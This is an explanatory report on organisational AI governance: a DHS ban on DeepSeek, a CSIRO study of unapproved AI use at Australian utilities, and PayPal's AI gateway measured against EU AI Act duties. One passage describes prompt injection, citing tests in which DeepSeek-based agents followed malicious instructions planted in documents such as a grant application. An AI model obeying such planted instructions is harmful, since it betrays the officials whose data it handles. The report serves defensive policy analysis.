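Mullin's order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase it reportedly does not define. Read narrowly, the phrase means products that contain a DeepSeek model or call DeepSeek's service. Read literally, it also includes an accounting program whose programmers asked a DeepSeek model to fix a bug, even if the finished program contains no AI. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls these third-party implementations a major challenge to track.

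For example, a grants officer at a civilian agency might want a summary of an application that contains unpublished research and the applicant's bank details. She could use DeepSeek in four ways, some without knowing it.

If she opens DeepSeek's own website or app, the application goes to servers in China. Mullin described this risk, and it is the use that a gateway handles best. Blocking DeepSeek's domains stops the website and the app, along with any agency program that calls DeepSeek's service directly. Administrators can also remove the app from phones that the agency manages. The gateway fails to block her only if she uses a private phone on mobile data.

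An agency might instead rent a model from an American cloud company, and an administrator might pick DeepSeek's. Microsoft and Amazon both began offering DeepSeek's R1 model within days of its becoming famous in January 2025. Prompts then go to the cloud company's domain, which also serves every other model the agency rents and perhaps its email. Blocking DeepSeek's domains has no effect, and blocking the cloud company's would stop much of the agency's work. A gateway that decrypted the traffic could often read the model's name, since a program calling such a service has to specify the model. But if the agency's own software runs in the same cloud, the request may never cross the office gateway. The administrator can switch the model off in the agency's cloud account, which also records its use. The agency doesn't need a supplier to declare anything, because it chose the model itself.

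In this case the application does not reach China, because a file of weights does not send data anywhere and the cloud company that runs it has no need to contact DeepSeek. The concern about the model's behaviour remains, and there is some evidence for it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, published tests of DeepSeek models that it had run from downloaded weights. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. A dishonest applicant could put such instructions in an application. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the figure may no longer hold, but moving the model to an American server would not have fixed the problem.

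The third possibility is that the agency has bought grant-management software whose "summarise" button uses a DeepSeek model. The officer's laptop connects to the vendor's domain. Even if the gateway decrypts the connection, it can detect only the grant application going out and a summary coming back, because the vendor's server chooses the model. The product may not mention DeepSeek anywhere. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, published a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 under the name R1 1776. Perplexity disclosed the model's origin, but a vendor could rename a model without telling anybody.

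If the vendor runs the weights itself in Virginia, the application does not reach China. If the vendor pays DeepSeek to process each request, the application goes to China through an American company. In both cases, the agency's gateway log shows an ordinary connection to an approved supplier. The second case is the most serious gap in a domain block, because it recreates the risk that the ban was meant to remove, and the block, which is the one control that works on the website, can't detect it.

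Finally, the vendor may use an American model trained partly on text that DeepSeek's models wrote, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek itself published models of this kind in January 2025, after training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. With such a model, the officer's prompt does not go to China. The only transfer was from DeepSeek to the developer, before the product existed. Some unwanted behaviour might pass from one model to another in training, but DHS's reasons do not include that. A supplier may not know whether its model was trained on DeepSeek's output, because the web is full of unlabelled chatbot text. In a September 2026 advisory, which Bot Mutiny describes, American agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models at the scale of billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A model trained on DeepSeek's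 output may therefore be learning indirectly from an American one.

| How the officer reaches DeepSeek | Does a domain block stop it? | How the agency would know | Does her document reach China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or website | Yes | Gateway log | Yes |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud | No | Its own cloud account | No |
| A supplier's product that uses a DeepSeek model | No | Supplier's declaration | Only if the supplier calls DeepSeek's servers |
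| A model trained on DeepSeek's output | No | Supplier's declaration, if the supplier knows | No |

The same weights could also run on the officer's laptop, where the prompt would not touch the network at all.

A narrow ban on the app fits the data risk well and is easy to enforce, but it misses vendors that call DeepSeek's servers without disclosing it. Banning the model everywhere covers those vendors but also rules out many uses in which no data goes abroad. The wider ban makes sense if DHS is mainly worried about how the models behave, though testing them would then be more informative than knowing their origin. Including distilled models is hard to justify by either data risk or model behaviour. DHS could have written two rules, one prohibiting any supplier from sending federal data to DeepSeek and another listing the models that agencies may not run. An agency can partly recover this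 distinction through exceptions by offering American hosting as its way of reducing the risk, but it would have to make the case to CISA for each product.

### What a supplier can declare

The agency relies on the vendor to tell it whether a product uses DeepSeek. FAR 52.204-30 requires a bidder to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it would supply or use anything banned, but defines this as a search of information the company already has, with no audit required. A vendor that rents its summarising feature from another firm can therefore answer honestly that it has no record of DeepSeek, because it has never asked that firm. The vendor must also pass the clause on to its subcontractors.

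Errors add up along such a chain. Suppose the agency buys from a software company, which rents its document tool from a second company, which rents its model from a third. If each company passes on a correct answer nine times in ten (an invented figure), the agency gets a correct answer about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and checking its own gateway more carefully would not raise that figure.

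Declarations also go out of date. A vendor can change the model behind a button in an afternoon without the customer noticing, and some products send each request to whichever model is cheapest at that moment. DeepSeek has competed hard on price, and in April 2026 it advertised a model as drastically cheaper, so a vendor under pressure to cut costs has a reason to switch. A useful declaration would name each model the product can call, the company that hosts it and the country where it runs, and would oblige the vendor to give notice before changing any of them. GSA could include such questions in the AI acquisition policy it issued in October 2026, which it can use immediately in new contracts, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

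Suppliers have reasons to answer truthfully. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, and an employee who reports it can receive a share of what the government recovers. Employees matter most here because the vendor's engineers know which model their product calls, while the agency's network team cannot find out. Regulators similarly learned of JPMorgan's private messages from someone outside the bank who held copies. But a supplier is liable only for what it knew, or recklessly or deliberately ignored, so the law is less of a deterrent to a small vendor at the end of a long supply chain.

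Agencies have an advantage over the banks because their staff lose almost nothing when DeepSeek is removed. Other chatbots do the same work, and few people will break a rule to use one particular brand. But because DeepSeek is so easy to replace, the order also achieves less. The order names no other Chinese company, although CyberScoop notes that officials have had similar worries about Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. A vendor that has to drop DeepSeek could switch to Qwen the same day, call Alibaba's servers in China, and truthfully declare that its product contains nothing from DeepSeek.

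## How 27 Australian infrastructure operators handle unapproved AI

An electricity or water company can easily block DeepSeek, because one developer runs the service from a few domains. The other AI tools its staff use are harder to control. An engineer at a water utility might draft a report in ChatGPT, ask Gemini about a regulation, and click an AI button newly added to software the utility bought years ago. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators how they deal with such use. Some of the operators look for unapproved AI with a cloud access broker, which finds and controls the cloud applications that an organisation's staff use.

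### How a broker finds AI use

The research firm Gartner defined cloud access brokers as a category in 2012. Companies were moving files and customer records to cloud services, and staff were opening those services from phones and home computers outside the office firewall. *What's a CASB?* (Coles, 2015) summarised a Gartner report which estimated that under 1 per cent of enterprises used a broker in 2012 and predicted that 25 per cent would by 2016. Many companies had first tried to block cloud services in bulk. Coles wrote that they could block only the services they had heard of, so employees moved to obscure ones that might be riskier. Coles was a marketing manager at a company that sold brokers, so the argument that blocking backfires was already being used to sell monitoring software seven years before ChatGPT.

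The simplest method uses records that the organisation already has. Microsoft's broker compares the destinations in firewall or gateway traffic logs with a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications (Microsoft, *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*). The catalogue has separate categories for generative AI, companies that supply models, and servers that connect AI agents to other systems. The broker then reports which applications staff used and gives each a risk score.

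How much the organisation learns depends on the equipment that produced the logs. According to Microsoft, logs from Zscaler's gateway include the web address, the user's name and the amount of data uploaded, while logs from Check Point's firewall include only the IP addresses of the machines at each end. A utility with Check Point logs cannot tell from these logs who used a chatbot, or whether that person sent a two-line question or a set of engineering drawings. By default, the broker also cannot find an application that is missing from the catalogue.

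A broker can also connect to services the organisation has approved, such as Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, and read their records. Staff often sign in to a new application with their work account, and Cloudflare's *Review out-of-band AI use* explains that a connected broker can list those sign-ins even if the organisation does not inspect its web traffic. These records do not include engineers who register with a private email address.

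The broker can stop an upload as it happens only if it sits in the path of the traffic. A forward proxy does this for managed devices, as the insurer's gateway does. A reverse proxy stands in front of an approved service, so all traffic to it must pass through the proxy, even from a private phone. According to ManageEngine, a software vendor, a reverse proxy does not show the use of unapproved applications, because that traffic never passes through it.

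An organisation that pays for ChatGPT also has to tell its own accounts from private ones on the same site. If it decrypts the traffic, its gateway can add a line naming the organisation's workspace, or shared account, to every request. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that OpenAI's servers read this line and refuse access to every other workspace, including personal ones. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes the same arrangement for Claude, including for software that calls Anthropic's models with an API key. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's documentation, lists similar controls for Slack and Dropbox. In all these cases, the organisation writes the rule but relies on the provider to enforce it.

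The ChatGPT control has gaps. People can use ChatGPT without an account, so the organisation also has to block the addresses that serve logged-out users. ChatGPT's desktop and phone apps accept only certificates on their own list, even when the device trusts the organisation's certificate authority. The apps therefore do not work properly under inspection until the organisation adds its certificate to that list on every managed device. The organisation can block the apps' domains instead, but that also locks out staff with company accounts. If a provider offers no control like ChatGPT's, the organisation can only allow the site or block it for everyone.

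The table compares the three main methods.

| Method | Unapproved chatbot on an office laptop | Private account on an approved chatbot | Chatbot on a private phone using mobile data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic logs | Found if the catalogue includes it | Usually not found | Not found |
| Connection to approved services | Found only if staff sign in with a work account | Not found | Found only if staff sign in with a work account |
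| Forward proxy with decryption | Found, including the text | Found, and blocked if the provider cooperates | Not found |

### The people interviewed

Between December 2025 and April 2026, the CSIRO team interviewed each organisation once by video call, usually speaking to a single manager, and spoke to 32 people in all. Ten organisations provide water and sewerage, ten energy and seven communications. Thirteen are public bodies, ten are private companies, and the rest are mixed or not-for-profit. Most have between 100 and 5,000 employees. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work.

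Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators in these sectors to register their assets, report cyber incidents and run a risk management programme. The Act does not prescribe particular technologies, so each operator decides what to do about chatbots. The study therefore helps show what regulated deployers do with AI when the law sets a general duty of security and leaves the method to them.

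Managers know what their monitoring has picked up and what they suspect, but they cannot know much about what staff do on their own phones. Only one of the 32 interviewees held a role that the study classes as security and risk, and two worked in architecture or IT operations, though some of the executives may have been responsible for security. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which may have brought in operators with an unusual interest in AI. The interviewees also had a reason to play down incidents, since they were discussing possible security failures with a government agency, though it promised them anonymity. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that the study may under-represent what happens on the front line. They give no counts for most of their findings, so readers cannot convert "several" or "many" into percentages.

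### What managers had noticed

Managers at 26 of the 27 operators described unapproved AI use as common. One estimated that close to 80 or 90 per cent of people used it, and another had used it to prepare a technical report. Staff mostly used it to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and write code. They used ChatGPT most often, but also Claude for coding and Gemini for research. Several operators had since provided an approved tool, usually Microsoft's Copilot, but staff kept using the public ones too.

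Some staff had sent sensitive material outside their organisations by putting engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys into tools such as ChatGPT. At one operator, staff caused a privacy breach by sharing code that contained personal information with an outside tool. Managers generally thought the incidents were minor, and none reported serious harm. One was reassured that an upload had contained no customer data and so raised no compliance issue. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that a drawing of a water or power network can be dangerous in the wrong hands even if it contains no customer data.

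IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises, found that one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. Shadow AI may not have caused the extra cost, because organisations that lose track of their staff's chatbots may also be careless about other things.

No manager had seen staff running unapproved AI agents, but this is weak evidence that there were none. At one operator, technically skilled staff had built their own AI systems for searching documents, and managers found out only when the staff wanted to share them. An agent running on a laptop can be just as hard to notice unless the laptop has software that looks for it.

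### One name that everybody blocked

DeepSeek was the only AI system that all 27 operators had specifically blocked, and they did so following the Australian government's advice. The government's direction did not bind private companies, but the ten private operators in the study blocked DeepSeek too. This is the study's most encouraging result for a regulator, because a public warning about one named service was enough to get every operator to block it.

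Blocking DeepSeek also caused unusually little disruption, because staff could easily switch to another chatbot. A manager who blocks it can cite the government's advice if anyone complains. A warning about ChatGPT would probably not have had the same result, because so many of the operators' staff were using it.

The operators made different choices about everything else. A few had blocked public AI tools altogether, some soon after ChatGPT appeared and others only after providing an approved tool. Several blocked selected tools, but most left the tools open and monitored them.

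### Monitoring and 1,300 alerts

When an operator learns from its broker or data loss prevention software that someone has uploaded a file to a public chatbot, somebody talks to that person. One manager described this approach as "not to block, it's to monitor, to understand, to educate, and respond". Another would tell staff who preferred ChatGPT or Claude that they could switch on some of the same models inside Copilot. Others showed a warning page about sensitive data, or turned off riskier features such as agents while leaving the chatbot available. Operators also used monitoring records to see what staff wanted before choosing which tools to buy.

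At one operator, data loss prevention software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, or roughly 60 every working day. If each alert took ten minutes to check, a day's alerts would take one analyst about ten hours. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues do not report how many of the alerts concerned chatbots or how many were false. At the invented error rates from the earlier insurer example, about 460 of the 1,300 would be false.

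Even a correct count of alerts is a poor measure of how much AI the staff used. The same operator's manager estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of staff used shadow AI. In a hypothetical workforce of 2,000, that would be at least 1,600 people, who on average set off fewer than one alert each in the month. Most of them may never have typed anything sensitive, or the software may have missed most of what they typed. Another manager thought data loss prevention worked only "to some extent".

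Monitoring leaves a record that an auditor could later ask for, but an operator that monitors without acting can get used to what it finds. Some managers cited the lack of serious harm as a reason not to tighten their controls, and one said the operator had not yet seen enough risk to justify drastic action. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that small breaches of the rules can become normal without anyone deciding to accept the risk. A regulator who accepted monitoring in place of blocking would need to ask how many alerts led to a conversation, and whether the same people kept triggering them.

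### AI that arrives in an update

Some of the AI that worried managers was inside software they had already approved. Suppliers switched on new AI features in products the operators had used for years, sometimes mentioning them only in the small print of an update. Staff then tried the features before anybody had assessed them. One manager complained that vendors could "change the model whenever they want" and did not disclose which model a product used.

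Gateway rules are almost useless when AI is added to an approved product, because the traffic still goes to the same approved domain, as it did with the "summarise" button in the grants officer's software. A catalogue of AI applications still lists the product under its old category. An operator could block the whole product, but may need it to run its business.

The new feature can also create risks that don't involve the network. One manager described AI that worked out colleagues' pay and other private information without breaking any access control. An employee may have permission to open a dozen documents but never take the time to combine them, which the AI can do in seconds. Data loss prevention software looks for sensitive content leaving the organisation, so it would not detect this.

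Operators have better ways than the gateway to control AI features added to approved products. Many products let the customer's administrator turn an AI feature off, and a contract that requires notice of a change of model can also require notice of new features. A general rule against unapproved AI is hard to apply to such a feature, because the operator has approved the product and the employee has only used it.

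### What staff tell surveys

Staff surveys can reveal AI use that managers cannot see, if people answer honestly. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,000 people worldwide for a study published in 2025. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, 58 per cent of employees regularly used AI for work. Of these, 70 per cent reported using free public tools and 42 per cent reported using tools their employer provided, so at least 12 per cent must have used both, much as the Australian managers described. Free public tools are not necessarily forbidden, but 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used it.

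*Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports a survey of 2,003 British employees that Microsoft commissioned in October 2025. It found that 71 per cent had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51 per cent still did so every week. Microsoft sells Copilot as the approved alternative, so it has an interest in a high figure. In June 2026, *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reported that two-thirds of workers used unapproved tools, and *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned ones. These figures are similar but measure different things, because an unapproved tool may just not have been assessed, whereas a banned one has been forbidden.

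In a survey of 2,000 people by BlackFog, a data security company, 34 per cent said they used free versions of tools that their company had approved (Milburn 2026, *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*). Blocking the tools' websites would also block the paid accounts, so stopping only the free use requires account controls like those for ChatGPT and Claude.

Senior staff may be less willing than others to accept controls. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security. Managing directors were also among those who broke JPMorgan's messaging rules. Half the Australian interviewees were executives or senior managers, who were in effect describing controls that applied to themselves, so their accounts need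 to be treated with caution.

Security companies that sell brokers also publish figures from their customers' traffic. These record what people did instead of what they said, but they cover only organisations that bought the product and applications that the product can recognise. They also tend to count tools, as the headline of *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT* (Cawley, 2026) does, and this can mislead. If staff at a utility sent 9,000 prompts a month to one approved chatbot and 1,000 to 50 unapproved ones, 98 per cent of its AI tools would have no oversight, but those tools would receive only 10 per cent of its prompts. *Shadow AI* (Durbin, 2025) cites another survey's estimate that organisations are unaware of 89 per cent of their AI use. A broker would probably reduce that share on an organisation's own network, but not on private phones.

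### Whether bans backfire

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in a post on 7 September 2026, *The hidden risks of shadow AI*, that organisations cannot solve the problem by blocking tools. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, told organisations that they "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" and should talk openly with staff about the tools they want, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The agency advised reducing shadow AI without expecting to eliminate it, although ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* presented the post as a call for a crackdown. *Your policy is why they went around you* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that staff will keep adopting new services where security policies "cannot meet business needs". The NCSC's opinion is independent, but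 it did not measure how common shadow AI is and relied mainly on Microsoft's figure of 71 per cent.

DNV, which sells security services, predicts in *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026) that the organisations with the fewest incidents will be those that offer safe, approved tools, not those with the strictest bans. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that earlier writing on shadow AI often criticises bans as counterproductive, but little of it draws on data from real organisations.

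Several of the Australian managers thought that strict blocking would move AI use onto personal phones, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations". Others pointed out that staff can photograph a screen. These were predictions, since the managers had no way to observe such use.

Interviews with a small and unusual group give direct evidence of hidden AI use under bans. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that did not allow generative AI, and some of them admitted using it in secret. They had stronger reasons than most, because as blind or low-vision workers they found the productivity boost particularly hard to give up. One person, to whom colleagues sometimes reported, had ignored other people's AI use several times because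 their work seemed to improve, and might not have answered truthfully if the company had asked whether its ban was working.

The one Australian operator that reported no shadow AI is the strongest evidence for a ban. Its manager credited the decision to block all unapproved tools early in ChatGPT's rise. The timing could well have mattered, because people who never start using a chatbot at work have no routine to give up. At another operator, staff were already using ChatGPT by the time it had a policy, and they kept using it.

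The manager who reported that blocking had worked would have given the same answer if staff had moved to their phones. A gateway block removes the traffic that would reveal shadow AI, whether people stop using it or use it elsewhere. The other 26 operators could see plenty of AI use partly because most of them allowed it on their networks. The difference between this operator and the other 26 therefore reflects visibility as well as behaviour, and separating the two would require a confidential staff survey. This operator's manager also mentioned databases dating from the 1980s, the kind of problem that leads staff to look for outside help. If a regulator ordered every operator to block all unapproved AI, it would probably receive many similar reports of success and be unable to tell which were true.

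A ban that some staff ignore can still do more good than harm, depending on the alternative. Durbin cites a survey in which 46 per cent of knowledge workers would not give up AI if their employer prohibited it. Suppose that staff at a utility send 100 sensitive documents a month to public chatbots, and that a ban stops all but 46. Monitoring would then have to stop more than 54 to protect the documents better than the ban. None of the Australian operators reported how many uploads its conversations with staff had prevented. The 46 per cent figure probably overstates how many documents would still go out, because staff can move a short question to a phone more easily than a long document.

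The calculation does not include the useful work lost under a ban. Workers in Microsoft's survey who used AI assistants estimated that they saved an average of 7.75 hours a week, but Microsoft paid for the research. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant loss of overall output among programmers during Italy's four-week ChatGPT ban, although it did not cover every AI tool. The benefits are probably real for many office tasks but smaller than users think.

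### What an approved tool changes

Staff who have an approved chatbot can obey a ban on public tools and still get help with their work. Several Australian operators therefore supplied Copilot before restricting public tools, and others planned to do the same. One manager intended to cancel staff's own subscriptions once Copilot arrived.

Some staff keep using consumer AI tools even when their employer provides an approved one. In Microsoft's survey, 28 per cent of employees said they turned to consumer tools because their company provided no approved option, but 41 per cent said they were used to using them in their private lives. The result is more credible because it goes against the interest of Microsoft, which sells an approved option. Australian managers also found that staff kept using public tools when the approved one lacked a feature or was harder to access. An operator whose approved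 chatbot is worse than the free one on people's phones will have trouble getting staff to switch, even if it blocks the free one.

The evidence best supports supplying a good approved tool, then blocking the public ones on managed devices and continuing to monitor for what the block misses. The experience of the 27 operators is consistent with this but does not prove it, because no operator measured use on private phones before and after.

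For many of these operators, how long staff wait for an approved tool depends on funding. Regulators set the spending of some utilities for four or five years at a time, and one manager said that an organisation working in five-year planning cycles could not move fast enough to benefit from a new technology. Another said that an operator could miss its chance if it had not foreseen the investment early in the cycle. If a security regulator ordered such a utility to block public chatbots immediately, the utility might wait years for permission to pay for a replacement.

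## PayPal's AI gateway measured against EU duties

Most of the Australian operators left public chatbots open and monitored the network. PayPal, the American payments company, instead built an AI gateway, a single entry point through which its engineers and its own software reach more than 100 models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Everyone who wrote the paper works for PayPal, so this is the company's own account. The gateway has much more information about each request than a web filter does, which makes it a good test of what a deployer could prove to a regulator about its duties under the EU's AI Act.

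### One request through the gateway

If a PayPal engineer asks a coding assistant to find a bug, the assistant sends the request to the gateway's own address. Because the gateway is the request's destination, it can read the request without posing as another site, which a web gateway must do to inspect TLS traffic.

An engineer's request carries a token tied to their corporate identity. A registered business application, such as a customer support tool, presents its own credential. After identifying an engineer, the gateway looks up the requested model in a registry of approved models and checks whether the engineer may use it. Access rules name senior leaders rather than teams, so an engineer who moves to another part of the company gets that part's access automatically. The gateway returns the same "not found" message for a forbidden model as for one that does not exist, so staff cannot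 probe for unreleased models.

PayPal's gateway keeps the keys to providers' services and attaches the right one only after the access check, so engineers never hold them. An engineer who avoids the gateway loses the company's paid models and has to find her own. A web filter has no equivalent control, so someone who avoids it can still reach the same chatbot.

The gateway also adds up what she has spent. If she has used up her allowance for an expensive family of models, it blocks that family and leaves the others available. Under a typical rule, the gateway emails her at 90 per cent of the limit and blocks her at 100 per cent.

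For applications that handle sensitive data, the gateway can then look for personal and payment details, using fixed patterns and a detection model that PayPal runs itself. Depending on the application's settings, it blocks the request, masks the details or replaces them with realistic substitutes. For example, it can replace a customer's card number with another in the same format, then restore the real one in the reply. Masking is simpler but can interfere with the task, since a model cannot apply an age rule to a masked date of birth. Sasidharan and colleagues say that detection reduces exposure but is not guaranteed to prevent every leak.

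Providers expect requests in different formats, so the gateway translates each request before sending it and each reply as it streams back. PayPal can therefore switch the provider behind a model without changing the application.

Finally, the gateway writes a usage record, even for requests it refused. The record holds the time, the user or application, the model requested and the model used, the provider, the number of tokens, the cost and the outcome, but not the text of the prompt or the reply.

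### When part of the gateway breaks

PayPal's access and data checks fail closed, meaning that a fault in a check stops the traffic. If the service that checks identity is down, the gateway rejects every request, and if a scan for personal data cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request. If the checks failed open, letting traffic continue without them, an outage would suspend the rules for everybody, and card numbers could leave the company unchecked.

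The service that collects performance metrics fails open, so traffic continues if that service stops working. The gateway can also carry more than 2,000 voice conversations at once, and stopping traffic could cut customers off mid-call, which would be worse than losing an hour of graphs.

A regulator would care more about the usage record than the graphs, and that record would have gaps if requests could continue when recording failed. An early version of PayPal's gateway had this fault because it queued records in memory and silently lost them when the queue filled up or a user disconnected early. PayPal moved the record into the log of the proxy, the program that every request passes through. Requests stop if the proxy stops, so little can pass unrecorded, although a crash can still lose a few seconds of entries.

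PayPal usually introduces new rules in "shadow mode", in which the gateway logs what it would have blocked but lets it through. An inspector would therefore need to know whether a rule was still in shadow mode on the day in question. PayPal could probably show this, because it keeps an append-only record of every policy change and distinguishes the version an administrator has saved from the version in force.

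### Speed, scale and a new target for attackers

In September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, and handled about 200 billion tokens a day. In a test at more than 2,200 requests a second, it added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and no more than 11 milliseconds for 99 per cent of requests. Real delays will be longer, because the test used a simulated provider and left out the scan for personal data and the processing of replies. The simulated users also shared one credential, so the gateway could check their identity from memory. But a model often takes seconds to answer, so even ten times the delay would hardly be noticeable, and a deployer could not reasonably object that an AI gateway is too slow.

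PayPal wrote more than 50,000 lines of code for its gateway, far more than a small insurer could manage. Smaller organisations can rent a gateway from a cloud company or install an open-source one. However, *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers slipped malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, and collected credentials from thousands of organisations. A gateway that holds the keys to every provider is an obvious target, as Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge. If a law pushed thousands of small deployers towards the same few products, a single attack of this kind would be worth much more to attackers.

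Sasidharan and colleagues do not estimate what share of PayPal's AI use goes through the gateway, which has no record of unapproved tools that bypass it.

### Dates and fines under the AI Act

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit assessment, and those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 5 bans some practices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties and added two bans.

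| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent, and on AI-made child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products |
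| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

No employer therefore has duties under Article 26 yet. Some will have none even after December 2027, because the Act exempts most systems already on the market by then until their design changes significantly, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside a recruitment tool would count as such a change. PayPal's gateway makes this easy, so a company could lose its exemption without its legal department noticing, though the gateway would record the date of the change.

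The largest fines are for banned practices, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most other duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving the authorities misleading information. For a large company, the limit in each case is the higher of the two figures.

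### Which duties a gateway could help to prove

Sasidharan and colleagues say that their gateway does not by itself establish compliance with any regulation. The table lists the main duties in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 26* and shows how far a gateway like PayPal's could support a deployer's claim to have met them.

| Deployer's duty | Evidence from the gateway | Where the rest of the evidence would be |
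|---|---|---|
| Use the system as the provider instructs | Some | The instructions, and records of how staff used the results |
| Assign competent people to oversee it | Almost none | Job descriptions, training records, reviewers' notes |
| Use relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls it | Some, if it scans the text | The data itself |
| Monitor the system and report risks | Some | Complaints and checks on results |
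| Suspend the system if it presents a risk | Strong | Other routes to the same system |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Some | The system's own logs |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using it at work | None | Letters and meeting minutes |
| Tell people that the system helps decide about them | None | Notices to applicants or customers |
| Public authorities: use only registered systems | Strong, if the approved list matches the EU register | The EU register |

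The gateway's evidence of compliance is strongest for the duty to suspend use. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. An administrator at PayPal can withdraw a model from everyone at once. The policy record would show when this happened, and the usage records would show the gateway refusing every later request. If staff can reach the system's models only with keys the gateway holds, these records come close to proving that PayPal stopped using the system.

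The Act's six-month rule applies to the logs that the high-risk system itself generates, so far as the deployer controls them, so the gateway's records may not satisfy it. A bought-in recruitment tool may log which candidates it scored and how, while the gateway logs only that the tool called a model. In that case, keeping the gateway's log does not discharge the duty to keep the tool's. A company that built its own tool on top of the gateway would have a better case for treating the gateway's log as part of the system's. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that these cover the particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

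The Act treats banks and other financial institutions as having met the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial law. They keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

The gateway can enforce only some of a provider's instructions. If a provider says that only trained staff may use its system, the gateway can refuse everyone else and record that it did. If the provider says that staff must not rely on a score without reading the file behind it, the gateway cannot enforce this. For human oversight, IAPP wants to see a named reviewer with authority to intervene, a trigger for doing so, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It says that an organisation chart is not enough. The gateway could show that the reviewer had an account, but that would not be enough either.

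Scanning for personal data can work against the input data duty. A scanner that masks every date in a CV to hide the candidate's age also hides how long she worked in each job, so the model will rank her without that information.

Article 5 is even harder to enforce at a gateway. An organisation can block a product sold only for reading employees' emotions, but a general model that accepts video may do the same thing on request. The ban on sexual images depends on consent, which a gateway cannot observe. For deployers, the amending law bans only use intended to make such material, not accidental generation. A filter that flagged such an image would give the company good reason to investigate, but it would not establish whether anyone had broken the law.

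### A recruiter ranks 200 CVs

A recruiter at a retail chain pastes 200 CVs for one job into a general model that her employer has approved, asks it to rank them, and invites the top 20 to interview. The chain runs a gateway like PayPal's, without the optional scan. The usage record shows that at 10.14 she sent about 180,000 tokens to a named model and got about 2,000 back, at a small cost to the company. The record would look much the same if she had asked for a summary of a long contract, so the company can't tell from it that she was ranking candidates.

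Suppose the same thing happens in 2028. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that this can hold even if a person makes the final decision, provided that the tool materially influences it. The law would still require the recruiter's judgment, but that judgment would not take the ranking out of the high-risk category. The Commission consulted on the draft until June 2026 and planned to publish guidance on the duties later, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*.

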